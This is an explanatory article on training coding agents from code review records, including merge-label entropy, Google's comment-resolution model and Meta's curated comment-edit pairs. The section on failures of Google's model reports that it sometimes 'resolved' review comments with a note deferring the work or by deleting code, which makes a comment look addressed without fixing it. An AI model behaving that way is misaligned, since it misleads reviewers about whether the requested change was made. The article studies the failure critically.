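# Code review comments and human corrections as training signals for coding agents

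## What a code review records besides the decision to merge

In code review, programmers read a colleague's changes before they enter the shared codebase, to catch bugs and poor design choices early. *Automating Code Review* (Tufano and Bavota, 2025) traces the practice to the formal code inspections of the 1970s, which gradually became the lighter, tool-based reviews that software teams use today. For most of that history people wrote both the code and the comments, but AI coding agents now write many of the changes. These programs use large language models to edit files, run tests and submit the result. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 submissions by five such agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from the code-hosting site GitHub, up to August 1, 2025.

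Most submissions end with someone accepting or rejecting them, and people who train agents can easily use that decision as a grade for the agent's work. Before the decision, though, reviewers may have written several paragraphs about what was wrong, and somebody may have rewritten a quarter of the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on AI-written submissions, argues that the final decision is not enough to understand how people review them. What can a model learn from the rest of the record, and how much of that record would mislead it?

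### One pull request from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that doesn't retry failed file uploads. The agent writes 40 lines that retry the upload. These lines form a *patch*, a proposed set of code changes shown as lines added and removed. The agent submits the patch as a *pull request*, which bundles it with a description and, later, the discussion and revisions. (Google calls a pull request a changelist, and Meta calls it a diff.) GitHub stores the patch as one or more *commits*, saved sets of changes that each carry an author's name and a message.

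The author name on a commit does not always show whether a person or an agent wrote it. Copilot's commits list the agent as author and the person who gave it the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). But Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that Codex's commits appear under the developer's own login and that fewer than 2% carry any marker of the agent. They had to leave Codex out when they counted who had written what, which removed 2,834 of their 6,774 merged pull requests.

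On GitHub, anyone with read access can comment on a pull request, and a person who submits a formal review chooses one of the three verdicts listed in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*: comment, approve, or request changes. Reviewers can also attach a *review comment* to a particular line. GitHub stores the text with its author, the time, the file and the surrounding code. Here the reviewers leave three review comments. One points out a bug that makes the code retry forever if the server stays down, so it needs a cap on attempts. Another wants clearer variable names, which is mostly a matter of taste. A third wants the program to note each retry in its audit log, a requirement nobody mentioned when they gave the agent the task.

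The patch's author then has to respond with a reply or a code change. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes this process at Google. Some comments are as simple as "typo!". Others are questions, such as whether a field can ever be empty, and the author has to work out that the reviewer wants a check for that case. The author typically edits the code, replies "Done" and marks the comment as resolved. But a *resolved thread* doesn't always mean that the code changed. Google's *Critique*, which describes the company's review tool, explains that the author may resolve a comment with just a reply. According to GitHub's *About pull request reviews*, the person who opened a pull request can also resolve the thread.

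Each round of edits produces another version of the code. Google's editing system takes a snapshot at every file save, and editors typically save automatically every 30 seconds. Public data is much less detailed. AIDev has no timestamps for individual commits, so *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) had to get them from GitHub to separate an agent's first patch from later revisions.

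In the upload case the agent makes no revisions. One of the project's maintainers does the work herself, using an option that GitHub's *Allowing changes to a pull request branch created from a fork* covers: a contributor can let maintainers add commits to the contributor's own pull request. A change that a person adds to an agent's pull request before the merge is a *fix-up commit*. The maintainer deletes 10 of the agent's lines and adds 18:

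- The bug fix replaces 4 lines with 5.
- The renaming replaces 6 lines with 6.
- The audit logging adds 7 lines.

The patch is now 48 lines long, and 30 of those lines are the agent's originals.

The last steps are approval and the merge. GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests, and only people with write permission can merge. They can also choose how much history to keep. GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes "squash and merge", which combines all the commits into one on the main branch. If the maintainer picks it, anyone who reads only the main branch will see 48 new lines and can't tell which 18 came from her. The *merge label* is the yes-or-no record of whether the project accepted the pull request, and here it is a yes.

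Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Projects merged 475 of them, and 214 of those (45.1%) had changed between submission and merge. The researchers read the later commits and found bug fixes in 47.7% of the 214, style changes in 23.4% and new features in 15.4%. A pull request could count under more than one type. Claude co-authored 34.1% of the revision commits, so a revision is not necessarily a human correction. The figures come from the first months of one tool, and the proportions have probably shifted because agents have improved a great deal since.

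Reviewers typically say less than this. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looked at 33,596 pull requests written by agents in the better-known projects in AIDev. It found that 61.38% had received no review, and that AI agents had written 71.58% of the comments. For many pull requests, then, the merge label is most of the feedback recorded.

### Three ways to train on a record

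A language model generates text in short chunks called *tokens*, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts those probabilities. Training methods differ in what the trainer has to supply.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate good answers. The trainer supplies a request and a good answer, and training raises the probability of each token in that answer. Frömmgen and colleagues did this with review comments. They inserted the reviewer's remark at the relevant line, formatted as an ordinary code comment, and trained a model to produce the edit that the author had made in response. Each training example is a *comment–edit pair*. The results depend on the quality of the answers, so if the author's edit had a bug, the model learns to write that bug.

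*Preference training* needs a *preference pair*, which is two answers to the same request with a label showing which is better. The training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Neither answer has to be excellent, so a corrected patch can be used even if it is mediocre. But the comparison is fair only if both answers respond to the same request. The audit logging case doesn't meet that condition, because the maintainer was working from a longer list of requirements than the agent was.

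In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts without an answer from the trainer. Each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from automated tests, another model, or a merge label. The drawback is that a single score covers everything the agent did. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and still earn only one success-or-failure score, whereas imitation gives the model feedback on every token. A low score for the upload patch doesn't directly identify the missing cap as the problem. The model would need many more attempts, some with a cap and some without, to learn that.

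### How little the merge label holds

Information theory makes it possible to put a number on this. The unit is the bit, which is the amount a person learns from seeing the result of one fair coin toss. If projects merge a fraction *p* of pull requests, the average information in a merge label is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The decision to merge or reject carries the most information, an average of exactly 1 bit, when half of all pull requests succeed. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that projects had merged 76.80% of 31,268 closed pull requests by agents. Putting *p* = 0.768 into the entropy formula gives an average of about 0.78 bits. A merge provides only 0.38 bits because it was already likely, while a rejection provides 2.1 bits.

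The exact figure depends on which pull requests one counts. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) restricted AIDev to projects with at least 500 GitHub stars, where 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests were merged. That is about 61%, or 0.96 bits. The Claude Code sample, with 83.8% merged, gives 0.64 bits. All these figures are averages for someone who knows nothing about the patch. Someone who can read the code and partly predict the outcome learns less from the label.

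When a model is instead shown the correct token, it can gain −log₂ *p* bits of information, where *p* is now the probability it had given that token, as *bits per sample* explains. An untrained model guessing at random among 100,000 possible tokens gains 16.6 bits from seeing the right one, but only about 0.0002 bits from being told whether its guess was right, because the reply will almost always be "no". Reinforcement learning provides more than that once a model is competent, but not a huge amount more per attempt. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a popular training library, repeats an estimate of roughly 1 bit per episode (one complete attempt) for the usual family of methods.

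The maintainer's 18 new lines hold roughly 180 bits of information, more than 200 times as much as the merge label, if each line has ten tokens and each token carries 1 bit. The 1-bit figure is deliberately low. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* roughly estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of model capacity per token of training text, and code is often more predictable than prose. The tokens per line and bits per token are both guesses, so the result shows only that the gap is large.

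The fix-up commit contains more information than the merge label, but that information isn't necessarily more accurate, so we can't conclude that the commit is 200 times more useful. Many of the 180 bits encode details such as the maintainer's choice of variable names. A model could learn from all of them and still infer, wrongly, that all retry code needs audit logging. A reviewer who misreads the patch and writes 500 words about a nonexistent bug produces far more bits than any merge label, but those comments are a worse training signal.

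The merge label is also an imperfect measure of code quality. In the Claude Code sample, projects rejected 92 pull requests and gave no explanation for 59 of them. Another five existed only to trigger automated checks, so their rejection isn't evidence of bad code. Merged code can have defects too. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tracked merged agent pull requests for 30 days and confirmed that 4.5% needed a *follow-up fix*, a later pull request that corrects one already merged. They consider that rate a minimum because their method could miss slower fixes and fixes in other files.

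### What the upload pull request could teach

A trainer with the full record of the upload pull request could build quite a few training examples from it, but most of them have a drawback.

| Method | Training example | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The original task, answered by the 48 merged lines | The answer includes 7 lines of logging that the task never mentioned |
| Imitation | The agent's code and the comment about the cap, answered by the edit from 4 lines to 5 | Few, provided the fix is right |
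| Imitation | The agent's code and the comment about names, answered by the 6 renamed lines | Another reviewer might have liked the old names |
| Imitation | The agent's code and the comment about logging, answered by the 7 new lines | A fair answer to the comment, but no evidence of a mistake by the agent |
| Imitation | The agent's 40 lines, answered by the review comments | Trains a model to review code, including this team's tastes |
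| Preference | The original task, with the 48 lines marked better than the 40 | Penalizes the agent for not guessing the logging requirement |
| Preference | The original task, with a 41-line version that has only the bug fix marked better than the 40 | Somebody has to assemble the 41-line version, and nobody has tested or reviewed it |
| Reinforcement learning | A score of 1 for the merge | Identical to the score for a flawless patch |
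| Reinforcement learning | A score based on how much the maintainer changed | Treats all changed lines alike |

In the last row, the maintainer removed or added 28 lines in total, which is a simple version of an *edit cost*. The renaming accounts for 12 of those lines, the bug fix for 9 and the logging for 7. Counting lines therefore makes the variable names look like a bigger failure than the bug, an upload that never stops retrying. *Code survival*, the share of the agent's lines still present at the merge, is 30 out of 40. It has the same flaw, because the maintainer removed 6 of the 10 missing lines because of their variable names.

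The merge label alone gives the trainer one example, an accepted pull request. The trainer must still choose which code to pair with the label. The final 48 lines include 18 that a person wrote, so using them credits the agent with that person's work, while using the agent's own 40 lines gives full reward to code that retries forever.

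## Google's model for resolving review comments

Google was training on comment–edit pairs before coding agents became common. Its reviewers write millions of comments a year, and a changelist's author spends an average of about 60 minutes working on it between sending it for review and submitting it. That time rises almost linearly with the number of comments. Frömmgen and colleagues trained a model to save some of that time by drafting the edit, which the author could apply with a click. The model is long outdated, but their 2024 paper is still useful because it describes which parts of the review record improved the model and which parts the team had to leave out.

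### From a comment to a suggested edit

The model came from DIDACT (Dynamic Integrated Developer ACTivity), a training framework. Maniatis and Tarlow (2023) explain in *Large sequence models for software development activities* that DIDACT trains models on the process of writing software, whereas earlier models mostly learned from finished code. Each training example has a state (the code file), an intent (such as a review comment or a compiler error) and an action (what the developer did next).

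In one example from the 2024 paper, a line of C++ stores a value through a pointer. If the pointer is empty, the program can crash, so the reviewer asks for a check before the assignment. The system inserts that request into the code and adds an instruction at the top of the file: "Please fix the code-review comments." If the file is too long for the model to read, the system cuts the lines farthest from the comment. The model then writes a patch that removes the line and puts it back inside an "if" statement.

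The same setup works for other tasks, such as fixing a compiler error, where the error replaces the review comment and the model still has to write the edit that resolves it. This let the team train one model on over 3 billion examples from many tasks, including repairing builds, renaming variables and predicting a developer's next edit. About 60 million of these, or 2%, came from code review. In this first stage, the team accepted almost any review comment, including ones from automated tools and ones about a whole file. They then fine-tuned the model on comment resolution alone, using only comments that a human had attached to a particular line.

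### When to show a suggestion

The model can produce an edit for any comment, but many of those edits are wrong and would waste developers' time. The system therefore shows only edits to which the model assigned a probability above some threshold. To set the threshold, the team ran the model on a few months of reviews held out of training and counted an edit as correct if it exactly matched the change the code's author had made.

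Suppose there are *N* comments in the test set, the model makes *s* suggestions above the threshold, and *c* of those are correct. Then:

precision = c / s

recall@X = c / N, at the threshold where precision equals X

For example, a strict threshold might give 400 suggestions for 1,000 comments, with 200 of them correct. Precision is then 50% and recall@50 is 20%. A looser threshold might give 600 suggestions with 240 correct, which makes precision 40% and recall@40 24%. Developers would get 40 more correct suggestions and 160 more incorrect ones.

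The team started with a target precision of 70%, but the first test users found it too conservative. When the team lowered it to 50%, users saw more suggestions and accepted them at the same rate. The final version used a target of 40%, because by then reviewers could reject bad edits before the author saw them.

The paper's recall@50 of over 66% doesn't fit these definitions, because if half of the suggestions are wrong, the correct ones can't cover more than 50% of the comments. The 66% may be the share of comments that received any suggestion. Frömmgen and Kharatyan (2023) seem to use that measure in the team's earlier announcement, *Resolving code review comments with ML*. They write that the model "addresses" 52% of comments at 50% precision, and then compare this with the share of live comments that got a confident prediction.

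Exact matching also counts some good edits as failures, such as a null check written in a slightly different style. The team therefore built a second test set of around 100 examples, small enough for one person to read through, and sometimes found that the model's edit was better than the one they had treated as correct.

### Keeping only the comments answered "Done."

The team kept a comment for training only if the code's author had accepted it immediately and given a single reply, "Done." Critique, Google's review tool, writes that reply at the click of a button. This filter raised recall by more than 20%, close to the 25% the team got from doubling the model's size.

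The paper doesn't analyse why this helped so much, but there are plausible reasons. A comment–edit pair is only useful if the edit answers the comment. In the upload code from the previous section, a reviewer might ask for clearer variable names, then drop the request when the author argues that the names match the rest of the project. The next version of the code will still contain changes, perhaps a bug fix, and without the filter the training data would pair the comment about names with that unrelated fix. In a long discussion, the reviewer may also ask for one thing and settle for another, so the final edit depends on messages that don't exist yet when the model has to make its suggestion.

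The filter removes comments that the author disputed or rejected, and those that took some discussion to resolve. In the remaining examples, the reviewer is always right and always clear. This did little harm to Google's tool, because the model could only output edits, not replies. It would matter more for a coding agent that has to deal with reviewers by itself, because the filtered set would have no examples of someone turning down a mistaken request or asking what the reviewer meant.

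It's unclear from the paper whether the team applied the same filter to the test comments. If they did, part of the 20% gain could come from an easier test, because comments that authors accept on the spot are probably simpler to resolve.

Wrong edits can also pass the filter, because Google designed Critique to trust authors and doesn't require a second review to confirm that they addressed minor comments.

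Google's *Code Review Responses* (Nimmala, 2026) asks engineers to add a short explanation whenever the code doesn't make it obvious how they dealt with a comment. In one example, a reviewer suggests a faster library, and the engineer replies "Done" but explains why they kept the simpler one. A filter that keeps only bare "Done." replies would drop that exchange, including the reason. If engineers follow the advice, bare replies will increasingly come from trivial fixes.

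### What the model copied from past authors

The team read samples of the model's suggestions, along with ones that test users had marked with a thumbs-down, and found three recurring kinds of failure.

The model sometimes "resolved" a comment by adding a note to the code that promised to do the work later. Human developers do this too. Two developers interviewed for *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* (2022) said that when a team agrees not to fix a known weakness, it usually just stays in the code as a comment. Nobody has published how often this happened in Google's training data, but an example in which the author added such a note and clicked "Done" would have passed the filter. A person normally gets the reviewer's agreement first, but the model had learned to write the note without it, which users disliked.

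The model also deleted large blocks of code around the comment. Deleting the code does resolve the complaint, and sometimes it's what the reviewer wanted. But a record of past resolutions often shows only that the code disappeared and the author said "Done," not whether the code was useless or had moved to another file. The confidence score may have made the problem worse. To delete a line, the model only has to copy text from its input, which is easier to predict than new code, so wrong deletions could still get high probabilities. The team blocked every suggestion that only deleted code, including the correct ones.

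The third failure was editing code far from the comment. Authors rarely change just one thing between two versions of a file, so the target edit in a training example can include changes unrelated to the comment. Some of those changes answered other reviewers' comments, but training only on examples with a single comment didn't improve the model, so those changes can't be the whole explanation. Authors also tidy up things nobody mentioned. When the team hid suggestions more than five lines from the comment, the share of opened suggestions that got a thumbs-down fell from 8.5% to 6.7%.

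All of these fixes hid bad output, and the paper doesn't describe any change to the training data that stopped the model from producing it. Hiding it was a reasonable way to ship a product, but the model had learned by imitation how authors resolve comments, which they sometimes do without fixing the code.

### From 1,000 comments to 49 edits, then 75

In version 1, the author saw a button next to the reviewer's comment and had to click it to view the model's edit. Google gave this version to half of its engineers for three months. Version 2 showed the edit to the reviewer first, while they were still typing, and then displayed it to the author without a click. Here is what happened to every 1,000 comments, converted from the percentages that Frömmgen and colleagues report:

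| Stage | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from human reviewers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model confident enough to suggest an edit | 343 | 490 |
| Reviewer lets the suggestion through | no such step | about 312 |
| Author opens the full suggestion | 107 | 107 |
| Author applies it | 49 | 75 |

(The paper's own table has 33.1% at the reviewer stage of version 2. But it also says that reviewers accepted 63.6% of the suggestions, and 63.6% of 490 is 312. The figure for the next stage fits 312 better too.)

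In version 1, most comments dropped out before an author looked at a suggested edit. The model's confidence was too low to suggest an edit for 657 comments, and authors never opened 236 of the 343 suggestions it made. Some authors wanted to argue with the reviewer, and others probably thought typing the fix themselves would be quicker. Authors applied 49 of the edits. If the model's precision in real use matched its 50% target, roughly 170 of the 343 were correct.

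People applied 75 edits from version 2, compared with 49 from version 1, mostly because version 2 made more suggestions. The share of suggestions applied rose only from 14.3% to 15.3%. The suggestions that reached code authors did improve in quality. In version 2, reviewers removed over a third of the suggestions, and authors applied 24% of the rest. The two versions also ran at different times and differed in several ways, so these figures can't show how much each change contributed.

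The reviewer stage is also a weaker check than it sounds, because the system passed a suggestion to the author and labelled it "Reviewed" even if the reviewer did nothing. Reviewers approved only some of the 312.

Timing had a surprisingly large effect on acceptance. At first the system waited 1.5 seconds after the reviewer began typing before it asked the model for an edit, and many reviewers had moved on by the time the edit appeared. The team cut the wait to half a second and made the model respond faster. Authors' acceptance rate rose by 18%, although the paper reports no change in the edits themselves. If acceptance had been used as a training signal, it would have partly measured how quickly edits appeared.

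The 7.5% figure is also generous, because it matches the best week after every engineer had version 2. Weekly rates in that period ranged from 5.4% to 7.5%. The rate had reached 9.4% during the trial with a smaller group. It also varied by programming language, from 7.1% for Python to 9.5% for Java, and the team had no firm explanation for the difference.

### Clicks and rewrites as feedback

Once the tool was in daily use, it produced a new kind of record of what people did with the model's suggestions. The team had hoped to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as a training signal, but this didn't work. Most people who applied an edit didn't click thumbs-up, and the click would have added little because applying an edit is already strong evidence that it was good. The bigger problem was that some people clicked thumbs-down because the edit was bad and others because the reviewer's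 comment was bad, so the totals were a poor measure of the model's performance.

Individual complaints were much more useful than the counts of thumbs-down clicks, which were no good for measuring quality. The clicks had led the team to the three failures above. Unhappy developers could also file a bug report, which automatically included the code, the comment and the bad edit, and let them explain what was wrong. The team received many of these reports and used them to build its small test set.

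Frömmgen and colleagues also considered edits that authors had opened but not applied as a source for their test set, but found them too noisy. The funnel for version 2 helps explain why. Authors opened 107 suggestions per 1,000 comments and left 32 unapplied. In almost all of those 32 cases, the author had since changed the code, so applying the edit would have meant merging it by hand with the newer version. In another case shown in the paper, the suggestion properly addressed the reviewer's concern, but the author chose not to use it. Using unapplied edits as the worse answers in preference pairs would have trained the model to avoid a lot of good code.

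The feedback that did go back into training was developers' rewrites of the model's suggestions. When a developer improved a suggested edit, the team added the comment and the developer's version to the fine-tuning data. These examples are attractive because they come from cases where the model was confident and a person still saw something to change, whereas an ordinary comment–edit pair may only teach the model what it can already do. The paper doesn't report how many rewrites there were or how much they helped.

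### Reviewers start writing for the model

Google added the reviewer's preview because reviewers had complained about version 1. They didn't like a model interpreting their comments to the author without their seeing the result first. Many of them use code review to teach new engineers, and a wrong edit attached to their comment could teach the wrong thing. (Meta also tried showing AI patches to reviewers, and according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) it slowed reviews down substantially.)

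The preview let reviewers watch the suggested edit change as they typed. Frömmgen and colleagues noticed that some reviewers began to do "prompt engineering", adjusting the wording of a comment until the model produced the edit they wanted. This was good for the product and probably accounts for some of the higher acceptance rate, so the 7.5% reflects both the model and how well reviewers had learned to use it.

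Showing reviewers a preview of the model's edit also changes how useful their comments are as training data. The original training pairs came from reviewers who had to make themselves understood to a colleague. A reviewer with the preview can stop typing as soon as the right edit appears. In one case the reviewer had typed only "I believe the recommended way" when the model suggested the refactoring they had in mind. Other reviewers began a comment with "there is a library for", couldn't remember the library's name, and got it from the model. If such comments go into the next training set, they will pair half a sentence with an edit that the earlier model wrote. The reviewer approved the edit, so the pair still has some value, but it contains much less of the reviewer's own knowledge than the original pairs did.

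The team's offline test could not measure any of this because it used reviews from before the tool existed, when nobody was writing comments for a model.

### What Google has published since

*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, June 2024) reported that engineers addressed over 8% of review comments with AI help. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* repeated the figure in January 2025, and Google doesn't appear to have published a newer one. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) still cites the earlier 7.5%. It distinguishes applying a suggested edit, which is all that Google's percentages count, from closing a thread and from repairing the fault.

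It is unclear how many of the applied edits were wrong or whether the tool saved time overall. In 2023, Google said it would run a 12-week experiment on developers' productivity, but the 2024 paper reports no productivity result from it, only an expectation that the tool will save hundreds of thousands of hours a year.

Google published this kind of evidence for a related DIDACT tool, which repairs broken builds. *Safely repairing broken builds with ML* (Johnston and Tang, 2024) describes an 11-week experiment that gave the tool to a random half of Google's developers. Those developers submitted about 2% more changelists per week. Google also found no detectable difference between changelists written with and without the tool's help in how often engineers had to undo them after release. These results don't carry over to review comments, because a training example for build repair ends when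 the code builds again, which a machine can check, while one for comment resolution ends when the author says "Done."

Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) describe a later model, Gemini for Google, in *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*. It is a version of Gemini further trained on roughly a trillion tokens of the company's internal data. A small part of that data consists of resolved review comments, each stored as the code before, the comment and the code after. In September 2025 Google randomly assigned 29,000 developers to either this model or the standard one for seven working days. Developers with the customized model needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation, and the code they accepted from it was about 17% more likely to survive into the final submission.

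That is a solid result, but it is for the whole mixture, which also included build fixes, internal documentation and logs of how engineers work. Kini and colleagues credit the review data with one specific gain. Their model scored 13% higher than standard Gemini on a public coding test where it had to write changes as search-and-replace blocks, which they attribute to reviewers' habit of attaching comments to specific blocks of code. I'd want to see more evidence for that explanation.

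The same model scored 6% lower when the test required unified diffs, a standard patch format that the paper uses in its example of a comment resolution. The paper also reports no training run without the review comments, a comparison that could show their effect.

Developers' rewrites are also still used as training data. In the final stage of training, Kini and colleagues used logs of engineers accepting, rejecting or rewriting edits that an AI tool had made at their request. As in 2024, there is no separate measurement of what the rewrites contributed.

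## Meta's trial of AI fixes for review comments

Meta paid people to read its training examples, whereas Google used an automatic rule that kept only comments the code's author had answered with a bare "Done." Meta's tool, MetaMateCR, does much the same job as Google's. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, which Meta's engineers released in July 2025, compares GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, with two versions of Meta's own Llama trained on different numbers of comment–edit pairs. All three models are long out of date, but few companies have described in this much detail how they check such pairs.

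### Two experts read 5,000 pairs

The team drew a random sample of human review comments from Meta's records, each joined to the patch that an engineer had pushed in response. They threw out any diff that had failed a build, a test or a linter (a program that flags suspicious or badly styled code). This left about 5,000 pairs, and two experts checked each one against three questions:

- Does the comment call for a code change at all?
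- Is it clear about what the reviewer wants?
- Does the patch actually do it?

They kept 2,900 pairs, or 58%. The other 42% were unfit for training even though the code had passed every automated check. Those checks don't test whether a change does what the reviewer asked. If a reviewer wants a cap on retries and the author only fixes a typo, the build still passes. The paper doesn't break down the rejections by reason, so it's unclear whether vague comments or unrelated patches were the bigger problem. It also doesn't report how often the two experts disagreed.

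The experts had a second job, because engineers often address several comments with one patch. In the upload pull request from the first section, the maintainer addressed three comments this way. Pairing each comment with the whole patch would give three training examples with the same answer. From the first example, a model would learn that a request for a cap on attempts also calls for renamed variables and an audit log.

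A script that splits the patch by line number won't always fix this. Suppose the reviewer disliked the name `n` for the attempt counter, and the maintainer changed it to `attempts`. Her bug fix uses the new name, so the program stops when `attempts` reaches five. If the script copies only the bug-fix lines into a training example, they refer to a variable that doesn't exist there. A person has to notice this and change the name back to `n`, which produces code that the maintainer never wrote and nobody has tested. Meta's lint, test and build results covered whole diffs, and the paper doesn't mention rerunning the checks on the separated pieces.

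### From 2,900 pairs to 64,000

The team fine-tuned a first model, SmallLSFT, on the 2,900 pairs. For a second, LargeLSFT, it hired contract workers with coding experience. An average of seven people worked for 14 weeks, each adding roughly 30 pairs per working day, and brought the total to 18,000. The team then trained a small Llama model on 7,500 of the human-labelled pairs to do the sorting. This classifier added 46,000 more pairs in less than a day.

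On 700 pairs held out of its training, the classifier had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.75. So 88% of the pairs it accepted were good according to the human labels, and it found 75% of all the good ones. At that precision, the expected number of bad pairs among the new ones is

46,000 × (1 − 0.88) ≈ 5,500

This would be nearly 9% of the 64,000 pairs used to train LargeLSFT, if the human-labelled pairs were all good.

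The estimate assumes that the new pairs resembled the test pairs. Precision depends on how many good pairs are in the pool to begin with, even if the classifier itself stays the same. The paper also gives the classifier's accuracy, 79%, and this is enough to work out the share of good pairs in the test, *g*. The classifier missed 0.25*g*. It correctly accepted 0.75*g*, and at a precision of 0.88 this means that it also accepted about 0.10*g* bad pairs. Together these errors must make up the other 21%:

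0.25*g* + 0.10*g* = 0.21, so *g* ≈ 0.60

That is close to the 58% that the experts kept. It also implies that the classifier accepted about 15% of the bad pairs. In a pool where only 40% of pairs were good, its precision would drop to 77% and the 46,000 would include about 10,700 bad pairs. The paper doesn't describe the pool. The 0.88 could also be an average over good and bad pairs. For another classifier in the same system, the paper gives an overall precision of 0.86 but only 0.81 for the class that matters.

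The 700 test pairs were a random sample of the 18,000 human-labelled pairs, so about 40% of the 18,000 should be bad too. But the paper counts all 18,000 towards the 64,000 training pairs, which would mean Meta trained its model on about 7,000 pairs that its own labellers had rejected. That would be strange, so the paper's description is probably incomplete.

The team accepted some noise because they reasoned that a large dataset can make up for a slight drop in quality. They didn't train a model on the human-labelled pairs alone, so the effect of adding the classifier's 46,000 pairs is unknown. LargeLSFT also had a context window eight times as long as SmallLSFT's, which may account for some of the difference between them.

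### Scoring a patch against the one a human wrote

Before release, the team tested the models on a separate set of 206 pairs that senior engineers had checked. The main score was *exact match* with the engineer's version of the file, similar to the measure in Google's offline test. GPT-4o matched 122 of 206 (59%), SmallLSFT 130 (63%) and LargeLSFT 140 (68%). The two Llama models differ by only ten matches, so the test is too small to show reliably how much the extra 61,000 pairs helped.

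The team also reported a "successful patch generation" rate of at least 97% for all three models. The paper's introduction describes this as producing a patch that compiles and passes all tests, but the methods section defines it as producing a patch that the system can apply to the file. Many wrong patches also meet that second definition.

As at Google, requiring a patch to match the engineer's file fails some good patches. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer asks for code that checks whether a dictionary (a table of named values) has a certain entry and adds it if it's missing. GPT-4o wrote the check with an old PHP function. SmallLSFT used the faster equivalent in Hack, a language Meta developed from PHP. LargeLSFT used a Hack operator that does the check and supplies the missing value in a single expression. All three do what the reviewer asked, but at most one can match the engineer's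 file.

Some of the fine-tuned models' advantage may therefore come from having learned Meta's house style rather than from interpreting comments better. Meta wants that style, so it's reasonable to reward it. But a patch that uses an outdated function scores zero, the same as a patch that ignores the reviewer completely.

Two studies of public code indicate roughly how many misses are acceptable. *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation* (2022) examined 100 edits that didn't match the human version and judged that 62 did what the reviewer had asked. In 56 of those, the human patch also contained a change that nobody had requested. For example, one reviewer wrote "Inline this variable" and the model did so, but its edit counted as a miss because the author had also changed something else. The 100 edits were the misses with the highest model confidence, so the share among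 ordinary misses is probably lower. *Exploring the Potential of Llama Models in Automated Code Refinement* (2024) classed 4 of 10 misses by ChatGPT and 14 of 29 by CodeLlama as valid, though only among tasks that the other model had matched exactly.

Meta's benchmark should have fewer of these false failures, because the annotators had separated out changes unrelated to the comment. If a quarter of LargeLSFT's 66 misses were valid fixes, its real score would be about 76%.

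Looser measures also have problems. Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli (2026), in *Consistent or Sensitive?*, propose "edit match", which accepts an answer if it contains every change in the human patch, even if the model made other changes. Edit match would still have rejected the "Inline this variable" edit, because the human patch contained the extra change. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), which evaluates AI reviewers, turns a human comment into an automated test. But one of its tests checks the source code for a particular type of text field, so a fix that raises the length limit on the existing field fails.

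There is a decent case for requiring an exact match. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) recommends it as the primary measure for this task because a tiny difference in code can change what the program does. Text similarity scores are also too high, because an unedited file is already very similar to the corrected one. Older research usually used exact match too. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) lists six earlier studies in which models wrote revised code, and five of them used it.

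The same problem would affect training, because an exact-match reward would penalise a model for some correct fixes.

### How many patches authors applied

In live use, GPT-4o first sorted comments into those that called for a code change ("actionable" ones) and those that didn't. A model then wrote a patch for each actionable comment, and Meta's systems ran the build, linters and tests on it. The author saw the patch if it passed, or if the reviewer had approved it. Here is what happened to every 1,000 actionable comments, worked out from the paper's percentages:

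| Model | Patches shown | Patches applied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 495 | 105 |
| SmallLSFT | about 585 | 161 |
| LargeLSFT | about 687 | 198 |

(The GPT-4o row uses the 10.5% in the paper's results table. The introduction gives 13%, but the abstract's claim of a 9.2-point improvement to 19.7% only works with 10.5%.)

LargeLSFT improved on SmallLSFT mostly because authors were shown more of its patches. They applied 28.7% of the LargeLSFT patches they saw and 27.6% of the SmallLSFT patches. The paper suggests that these rates were similar because a similar number of diffs displayed patches from each model, but that is hard to reconcile with its own percentages. Since most patches presumably reached authors by passing the automated checks, a trainer might have got much of this gain from build and test results, without any review comments.

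The comparison between models was also not randomised, because Meta gave each new model to everyone at once. SmallLSFT was released over Christmas and the new year and LargeLSFT in February 2025, so something other than the model could have changed the rates. But GPT-4o's rate was almost the same in two earlier periods, at 10.7% and 10.5%, so authors' habits don't seem to have been changing quickly.

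Meta's 19.7% and Google's 7.5% aren't directly comparable. Google's figure covers all comments by human reviewers, while Meta's leaves out every comment that the classifier judged not to need a code change. The paper doesn't give the number of comments left out.

### Reviewers slowed down when they saw the patches

Meta tested the first two releases, both using GPT-4o, in randomised trials. In the first trial, from October 17 to November 21, 2024, one group of engineers worked with AI patches and a control group worked without them. Diffs with AI patches spent 5.5% longer in review, and reviewers spent 6.7% more time looking at them. (The paper's text gives 5.5% for both, but its results table gives 6.7% for reviewers' time.) The time from publishing a diff to closing it rose by 3%, which could have been due to chance.

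The team withdrew the feature and asked engineers what had happened. Reviewers felt responsible for a patch that a model had written from their comment, so they checked it before accepting the diff. Reviews took longer when more patches were shown, even if reviewers looked at them without accepting or rejecting any.

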